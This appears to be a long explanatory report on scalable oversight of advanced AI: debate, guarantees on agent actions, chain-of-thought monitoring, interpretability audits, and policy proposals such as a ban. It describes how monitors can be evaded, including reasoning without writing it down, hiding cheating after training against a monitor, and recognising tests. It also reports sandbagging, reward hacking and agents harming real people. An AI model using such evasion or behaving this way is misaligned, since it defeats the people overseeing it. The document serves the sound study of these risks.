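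In Wargames, the AI's skill barely depended on its general capability, so the low success rate mostly reflects how hard the game is for a weak overseer. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better because they more often wrote a fault that worked, but their working faults were no better hidden than those of weaker models.

All four percentages are projections. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. In the Backdoor Code games the models played, even the strongest authors did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The 10 per cent figure comes from extending the fitted lines.

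*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem with the Debate result. The questions were equally hard throughout, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers. If so, we can infer little from their improvement about whether they could judge a debate on a question they couldn't answer themselves.

### How many steps a chain should have

A chain with more steps has a smaller gap at each step but more places to fail. Engels and colleagues assume that every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

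Suppose the top system is G points above the first overseer in general capability, the chain has n equal steps, and each point of general capability adds one point to both sides' game ratings. Let A be the overseer's advantage in the game against a system of equal general capability. At each step the overseer is then G/n − A points behind, and

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n

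The table shows the results for a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success in an even game (A = 0) | Success in a game that favours the overseer (A = 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 65% |

In the even game, the overseer is the weaker player at every step and wins each one less than half the time, so every extra step lowers the chance that oversight succeeds. In the game that favours the overseer, using two steps replaces one contest that it would probably lose with two that it would probably win. Beyond about four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Engels and colleagues proved that when the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, which is 4.6 here.

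A chain therefore helps only if the overseer starts with an advantage or gains one as both sides get stronger. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the fitted lines rise faster for the overseer, so longer chains work better when the gap between the two sides is larger. In Backdoor Code, they rise faster for the system being overseen, and a single step is best once the gap is large enough. The percentages for a 400-point gap were already calculated using the best number of steps for each game.

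The model assumes that the steps are independent and that a system which has passed oversight can be trusted to oversee the next. But a system that fooled its overseer would go on to judge its successor, and its errors could spread up the chain. Similar AI systems might also share blind spots. The requirement that every step succeed is too strict, however, if people can discover a failure later and go back a step.

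### Human judges and their biases

A person who judges an AI's answer will often know that the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested the effect of knowing this in two studies. In one, 192 people answered questions about medicine, law and the constructed language Lojban, with help from a chatbot whose answers were right 75 per cent of the time. After questioning the chatbot, they were right 71 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand did not improve their overall accuracy, but it helped when the chatbot was wrong.

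In the other study, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The freelancers were right about 74 per cent of the time, barely more often than ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers.

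Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. On factual questions, the participants may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy no longer improves on the AI's own answers once the AI knows everything its users know.

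Debate did help people in a larger experiment. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy made no significant difference. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

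People can therefore change their minds in the right direction, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than a coin toss. Weaker AI models were less consistent judges. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Style and speaking order can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a slanted style, such as needless jargon or extra length, which moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first, and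 41 per cent when it spoke second.

The researchers kept only slanted debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average slanted argument would probably have less effect. But they also told the debaters which styles to use, and a system that learned from thousands of verdicts might find more effective ones. A slanted style doesn't necessarily favour falsehood, since it can help the honest side as much as the dishonest one. But it weakens the link between winning a debate and being right, and verdicts are useful for training because of that link.

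Some of these problems may be fixable. Designers can show each debate in both orders. They could also tell judges to look for physical evidence, since participants who cited it to explain their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. But better judges may look for physical evidence anyway, so the comparison doesn't establish that telling people to do so would help.

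### Critics that help and critics that mislead

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see everything the others saw. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

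In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. An input that makes a program fail may be hard to find, but once a critic finds one, the judge can check it by running the program. The judge has much less to check when a critic says that an economic policy will fail.

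Debate may also be a poor format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. A judge who relies on the advisers' agreement has little protection if both make the same mistake or both try to mislead.

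Training is a harder test than a single debate, because the system adapts to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Before training was a third complete, about 90 per cent of the solutions contained text that imitated the judge or the absent critic.

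The researchers then added a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. With this debate setup, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and stayed near the peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because on most tasks developers have no answer key they could use to decide when to stop training.

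Training by debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead models to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict the players. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic often invented quotations, though letting the first model reply made the verdicts more reliable. The experiment is good evidence that debate can slow proxy failure. But the judge's approval was still a proxy, and confirming that the restrictions worked required people who could check the verdicts against the truth.

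### Guarantees on what an agent does

Debate helps a judge assess answers. An overseer can also limit an agent's actions, and here researchers have obtained statistical guarantees. In the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for usefulness. Weaker overseers also score every action. A penalty Δ measures how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system takes the action with the highest value of

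U − λΔ

where λ sets how cautious it is. After each action, λ changes according to whether the action broke the rules:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − target)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the target is the acceptable rate of violations, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5 per cent and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to offset one violation, so λ stays level only if one action in 20 is a violation. If violations are more common, λ rises until the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always takes the safe default. So the long-run rate of violations cannot stay above the target, whatever situations the agent meets.

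The guarantee holds even with poor overseers, but λ then has to rise further to prevent violations, and the agent gets less done.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real programming problems. About half the time, they secretly told the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to put a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers.

| Setting | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
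|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept violations near or below the target, but with a 5 per cent target the agent solved only half as many problems as without oversight. The guarantee also applies only to the average violation rate over the long run. A system that is safe 95 per cent of the time can still cause a catastrophe on its first violation, and Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to very rare disasters.

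For a superintelligence, the greater difficulty is that λ adjusts only to violations that somebody detects. In the experiment, the researchers knew which solutions were flawed because they had asked for the flaws. The guarantee still holds with some random error and delay in the reports. But if overseers consistently miss a kind of harm, λ will keep falling while the harm continues.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses whether to act alone or ask, and a person who chooses whether to trust it or intervene. If their incentives meet certain conditions, any increase in the agent's independence that benefits the agent cannot harm the person. The person can intervene only when the agent asks, so the result is about designing incentives for a cooperative agent and offers no protection from one whose interests conflict with the person's.

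### From current models to superintelligence

The evidence partly supports the sceptics. In the projections by Engels and colleagues, oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap between the overseer and the AI grows, and in three of the four games it succeeds less than 14 per cent of the time at a gap of 400 points. Human judges are easily swayed, and checking an AI's answer can make them more confident in its mistakes.

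The evidence also suggests that the form of oversight matters. Greater capability helped overseers more than their opponents in three of the games, and a word limit on critiques determined whether a critic kept a judge accurate or exploited it. The difference between 51.7 per cent and 9.4 per cent is weak evidence, because random guessing accounts for most of it. Designers can therefore improve the odds by choosing tasks and rules that favour the overseer, at least while the capability gap is modest.

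All these experiments used systems far weaker than a superintelligence. The strongest models that Engels and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. In the four games, the models deceived because they were instructed to play a role, not because they had learned to deceive for their own ends. Judges and debaters were often similar models, whereas a superintelligence might fail in ways that no human judge would think of.

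Researchers can score these experiments because they know the right answers. Some experiments use a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with an AI assistant and experts check the non-experts' conclusions. No expert would be more capable than a superintelligence, so experts could not check the results in this way.

Engels and colleagues hope more realistic games will eventually yield an estimate of the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the risk that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They add that the risk accumulates if people have to repeat the process. The present games are too simple, and the models too weak, for the current figures to serve as estimates of this constant.

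Failures in these games are more informative than successes, because a method that fails across a small capability gap will probably do worse across a large one, whereas success across a small gap may not carry over. Debate is a partial exception, because it needs a critic that is better than the judge. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, debate failed where the critic had no such advantage, so a stronger critic might have helped, provided that the judge could still check what the critic pointed out.

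## Monitoring an AI system through its written reasoning and its internals

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so an overseer who reads it may find a plan before the system carries it out. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network. Both are ways to improve a system's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

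### Why models write down their reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much reasoning it can do before it writes the next token. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of reasoning. It cannot solve a 500-step problem in a single pass if each step depends on the one before. But if it writes down the result of step 100, it can read that result back and continue.

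Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, saw models' written reasoning as a fragile opportunity for oversight. They pointed out that a model has to write its intermediate steps on hard enough tasks, but may write them only out of habit on easier ones. Training can easily change a habit, so oversight can rely much more on the need to write, although that need shrinks as models become more capable.

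Written reasoning is most useful to a monitor when an action looks innocent. If an agent deletes a company's backups, the monitor can see the problem from the action alone, but if the agent fails a test of hacking skill, its answers may look the same whether it lacked the skill or failed on purpose. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports on research into cases like this, where the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

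In early 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared two monitors on a model that cheated at coding tasks. The monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for the one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* later reached the same general conclusion with a larger set of tests.

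The paper behind those tests, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the bad cases and clears 80 per cent of the harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags every case catches all the bad ones but scores 0, because it clears none of the harmless ones. By this measure, models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Developers can therefore gain some monitorability by running a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more computing time.

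### What today's oversight depends on

In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a survey of how such methods might stop working. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They concluded that oversight rests on "contingent properties" of current systems, meaning features that these systems happen to have and later ones may lack.

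| Evidence | Why it is useful now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Models often reason in text that people can read | Models reason without writing, or control what they write |
| Actions | Many harmful actions are obvious | Harmful actions look like ordinary work |
| Messages between agents | Agents communicate in text | Agents exchange data that people cannot read |
| Internal activity | Some of it corresponds to concepts people know | Models may use concepts that people do not have |

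Audits before release depend on another such property: that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Taylor and colleagues found that models' ability to recognise tests was already threatening the validity of some audits.

The experts disagreed on several points that would change the outlook for monitoring. Some expected developers to move to models that reason entirely in internal states, which would remove the written record, while others did not. They also disagreed about whether watching and blocking a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm, and whether a model trained to be open about its reasoning would stay open outside training.

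Taylor and colleagues accept that any particular pathway is uncertain and base their argument on all twenty together. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 88 per cent. But a single pathway might weaken only one kind of evidence, so the count makes the problem sound worse than it is. Their ratings cover the period before AI can fully automate AI research, so they apply to systems well short of a superintelligence. If oversight degrades that early, there is little reason to expect it to recover by itself later.

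AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published with the survey, describes existing techniques as largely working well for current systems. It also warns that some losses could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on.

### From 6 minutes to 40

AISI had been tracking some of these properties and published the results on December 2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

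The largest change was in the difficulty of the problems that models can solve without writing any steps. AISI's researchers rated mathematics problems by how long a student who does well in mathematics competitions would need to solve them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

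The exact size of the jump is uncertain. AISI had tested Astra before its release in September and put the figure at about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports AISI's warning that contamination may have inflated that estimate. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data, it could have recalled the answers instead of working them out.

A separate study suggests that the jump was unusual. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Gould, Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on more than 30,000 questions covering mathematics, coding, strategy and other subjects. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models could answer at that success rate had doubled about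 once a year since 2019. At that pace, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. The two studies used different questions, so their figures in minutes are not comparable, but a single new model would not normally bring several years of progress.

Many of the plans that people worry about would take much longer than forty minutes of a student's time. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days working out how to convince a scorer, and an agent doing the same today would probably still have to write down much of its reasoning. But a harmful decision may need much less reasoning. A skilled programmer, for example, can think of a way to weaken a piece of code in a few minutes. The time a problem takes a student also doesn't establish how well a model can plan silently, because skill at mathematics may not carry over to deceiving people.

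AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models were better at this but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often such omissions happen in ordinary use. OpenAI found a similar change when it tested whether its models could follow instructions about their reasoning. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length, reports that for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent.

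In some simulated tests with weak safeguards, recent models told to evade a monitor also succeeded more often than earlier ones.

By September 2026, Astra had far more control over its reasoning than its predecessors, which made a reassuring finding from March out of date. OpenAI had reported then that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. OpenAI took this as a sign that models would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

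### Why better prediction makes reasoning less visible

OpenAI researchers looked for the causes in November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They found that improvements in pretraining are associated with a greater ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text.

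Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The link probably exists because much human writing leaves out intermediate steps. A textbook may give only the answer to an exercise, and a detective novel may name the culprit before explaining the clues. To predict the next word in such a text, a model has to work out the missing steps without writing them down.

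Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a network's design improve the reasoning a model does without writing it down. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

They describe both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out, and one that can control its reasoning may have no reason to do so. But OpenAI's direct tests of Astra support the same conclusion, showing that its reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

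If lower perplexity makes a model's reasoning less visible, developers can lose the warning signs in it without ever training against them. Pretraining rewards prediction whether or not people can read the model's reasoning, so the reasoning stays readable only while that happens to help prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) asks all the leading AI companies to publish how perplexity and unwritten reasoning are related in their models, as OpenAI has done.

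People disagree about how much of Astra's change this explains. OpenAI attributes the change to a jump in intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for capability alone to explain and considers several other possible causes. One is recurrent depth, a design in which text passes through some of the same layers more than once. In the simplified network, running all 100 layers three times would allow 300 steps of reasoning with nothing written down. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little of this and that the effect on monitorability has been minimal. Another possible cause is that later models are trained on a growing amount of text about how AI companies monitor their models.

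The disagreement matters because a company can reverse a design choice, whereas if capability alone is responsible, developers can keep reasoning visible only by finding a new method or giving up some capability. Wang and colleagues found both better prediction and changes in design, which supports a mixture of causes, but they did not report how much each contributed to Astra.

OpenAI relies heavily on this kind of monitoring. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". He also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak, which recommended that developers measure and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice has turned that recommendation into a report that companies file with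 the EU's AI Office.

### When the monitor becomes the target

Developers can also make a monitor less reliable by training the model against it, because reducing alarms then becomes the target. The model can meet that target by behaving better or by leaving out the words that set off the alarm.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning 80 times, and a monitor flags all 80. The developers train the model until the monitor flags only five. Two very different outcomes would look the same to them:

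| | Cheating that the monitor flags | Cheating that it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After training, if the model cheats less | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| After training, if it mentions cheating less | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Baker and colleagues found that their penalty slightly improved the model's behaviour at first, but that under strong training pressure the model learned to hide its cheating. They therefore recommended that developers avoid training directly against what a model writes in its reasoning.

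The amount of pressure matters, as it did for reward models, and a small amount may do little harm. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure to cause a loss, and aims not to grade reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic has made the same mistake, and suggests this as a possible reason why Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did before Astra.

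A developer could tell the two outcomes apart with a second check, such as having people read a sample of the model's actions, but only if that check is not used in training. Even then, a developer who keeps retraining until the model passes both checks is selecting for models that pass them. Selecting among a few finished models applies far less pressure than rewarding millions of individual outputs, but the pressure grows with every attempt.

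Another option is to reward readable reasoning without using a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. This is measured as mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always reveals the answer carries 1 bit of information. If it lets the reader guess correctly nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits.

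The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, including one trained against a monitor. It also improved monitorability in unmodified models, whose reasoning became a better guide to whether a response would be unsafe.

This is encouraging, and the method avoids the most obvious form of the problem because there is no alarm to evade. But the amount of information is still a proxy for what an overseer wants to know. Reasoning that consisted only of "I will answer yes" would carry the full 1 bit without explaining why the system chose that answer. An overseer would need other evidence that a stated motive was the true one.

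### Reading the network itself

A network's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers interpret them in three main ways, each more ambitious than the last.

A probe is a small program that checks a model's activations for one thing. To build one, researchers might record the activations while the model gives true answers and while it lies on instruction. They then find a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the lies and low for the true answers. Running a probe takes little extra computation, and Taylor and colleagues reported in May that AI companies had begun to use simple probes in some products.

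The main weakness of probes is the examples used to train them. Researchers have plenty of lies that a model told on request, but very few that they know it told for its own reasons, so a probe that recognises the first kind may miss the second. Training a model against a probe would also make the probe a target, as it would with a monitor that reads text.

Features are patterns of activity in a network that correspond to concepts. Some neurons, the basic units of a network, stand for a single concept, as researchers at first hoped all of them would. Most respond to several unrelated concepts, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A method called a sparse autoencoder finds these combinations. It learns a long list of them and tries to rebuild the network's activity at any moment from only a few, which tends to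 produce combinations that people can recognise as concepts.

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, rather than merely appearing alongside the topic.

A circuit is a group of connected features that perform a piece of reasoning. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to activate the feature for Austin. The intermediate step, Texas, appears in the network even if the model writes only "Austin", so circuits could in principle replace some of the evidence lost when a model stops writing its steps.

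### Amodei's case for urgency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument for this research in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He starts from the fact that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so there are no written instructions to look up.

Amodei's strongest reason for looking inside a model is that its behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, since a deceptive model would try to behave well. He compares testing for deception by conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Being unable to see inside a model also makes it hard to show that a danger exists. People who suspect that a model seeks power cannot catch it thinking about doing so, so the debate stays theoretical.

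Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal most of a model's faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could scan a model, train it further to fix a fault, and scan it again. But if they kept retraining until the scan found no faults, the scan would become a target, which would carry the risk described above.

The work is urgent because powerful AI might arrive before such a scan exists. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that the scan would exist between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable" to deploy such powerful systems while people knew nothing about how they worked. Anthropic set itself the nearer goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

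That last step is weaker than the argument about deception, because people can control many things without knowing their mechanism. A footnote to the essay lists economies among the systems that people understand, and sometimes control, only in principle. Examining a system's mechanism is most valuable where checks on its outward behavior fail, as they do when a system behaves well only while people are watching.

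Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3 per cent or less of the concepts in the medium-sized model. Researchers had also traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

### What audits have found

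It is impossible to tell whether a method detects "most problems" without knowing how many problems there are. Researchers get around this by planting a problem and asking others to find it.

Amodei describes one such exercise, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden aim. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could examine its internals and its training data. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, but they could also see the data, so the exercise does not show how much each contributed.

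A harder exercise, which AISI published in December 2025, had a worse result. It tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared several models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising than those that only studied their answers, but they also raised false alarms about models that were not sandbagging.

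Researchers have also used models' internals to check other tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to the model's awareness that it was being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Without examining its internals, they would have had no direct way to tell how much of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Such awareness has since become more common. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests.

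This is real progress, but it is much less than the scan Amodei described. Simple probes are in use and researchers can answer particular questions about a model, but no published audit supports the claim that anyone can reliably detect most of a model's problems. In their May survey, Taylor and colleagues called methods that examine internals a promising backstop, but judged them not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere and said the more advanced ones were still experimental. OpenAI, which depends more on written reasoning, was only investigating activation-based methods when it released Astra.

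### Whether several imperfect methods are enough

These methods can be combined. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes OpenAI's tests with three monitors: one given a model's reasoning, one given its actions, and one given both. Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of earlier models, but the actions-only monitor did better on Astra than on those models. The monitor given both, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, still worked reliably. In one test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem on the side without revealing this in its reasoning, and the combined monitor caught it every time.

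OpenAI infers that a model can hide only misbehaviour that it can plan without writing. The commentary replies that written notes can help with a plan without revealing it. For example, someone plotting a revolution might record train times in a notebook, even knowing that the secret police would read it. This is a good objection, because a monitor that reads every word can still miss a plan if the incriminating part is short enough to stay unwritten and the rest looks like ordinary work.

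One argument for combining monitoring methods is that together they miss fewer harmful actions. If each method misses 20 per cent of them and the failures are independent, two methods together miss 4 per cent and three miss 0.8 per cent. By this argument, people can rely on several partial views of a system instead of a complete understanding of it.

The result is very different if some harmful actions evade every method. The last column assumes that 5 per cent do, while each method alone still misses 20 per cent.

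| Methods | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if 5% of actions defeat every method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |

In that case a fourth method is hardly worth adding. More methods also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, three together could flag nearly 3 per cent, and somebody has to deal with every false alarm.

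There is little direct evidence about which column is closer to the truth. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several families of methods for analysing models' reasoning, and tested them on cases unlike those used to develop them. Some tasks were too hard for every method, as in the last column. On others, only particular families failed, so combining them with different families would help. OpenAI's results for Astra also suggest that methods can fail separately, since one monitor got better while another got worse.

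Safeguards may also fail together for other reasons. Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models, and similar models may miss the same problems. A model that recognises tests can spoil several kinds of evidence at once, because developers use tests both to audit the model and to find out how well their monitors work. An organisation's decisions can also undermine several safeguards at once. In June, OpenAI's staff let their agents' run continue after an alert, and a better monitor would not have helped given that decision.

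The calculation also holds only if harmful actions occur roughly at random. A capable system with its own aims might look for actions that every method misses, and if it found them, the 5 per cent figure would no longer apply. To find them, it would have to know a lot about the monitors and plan around them. Today's systems would probably have to do much of that planning in writing, but the amount they can do without writing it down is growing.

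Methods are less likely to fail together when they depend on different things. After its own agents acted against real people over the summer, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. A network block works even if no one can read the agent's reasoning, and even if the agent knows it is in a test. But AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so a more tightly confined test may reveal less about what the agents could do.

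## What people conclude: a ban, a slower pace or stronger institutions

Nobody can yet show that monitoring would catch a superintelligence working against people, and some of the evidence that monitors rely on is disappearing. Some people who agree on this want governments to ban superintelligence, some want companies to build it more slowly, and others care less about how capable AI becomes than about what institutions allow it to do. Each proposal relies partly on the arguments about proxies and understanding, and partly on premises about politics and economics.

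| Proposal | What it needs from the two arguments | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | People will be unable to control a superintelligence when somebody can first build one | Governments can enforce the ban, and it costs less than the risk it removes |
| Slower pace | People cannot control one yet but could learn to | Oversight catches up during the extra time, and rivals slow down too |
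| Stronger institutions | Proxies will fail and people will not understand everything | People decide how much power a system has, and can resist pressure to give it more |

### The case for a ban

MIRI reaches its conclusion in five steps:

1. AI will not stop improving at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
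5. Governments can prevent this if they respond aggressively enough.

The claim about wrong goals is MIRI's version of the argument from proxies. MIRI expects AI to pass the human level partly because the birth canal limits the size of human brains, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". A ban on these grounds could end once the methods were good enough. ControlAI gives a similar reason on *Superintelligent AI*, the website of a campaign that more than 125 UK lawmakers support: "No method exists to contain or control such a system."

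If control is impossible, as Yampolskiy argues, superintelligent AI would have to be banned forever. That is much more to ask than a temporary ban, because even a small yearly chance that somebody breaks the ban adds up over time. The impossibility proofs are also too weak to justify a permanent ban, since they do not rule out acceptable control of a particular system.

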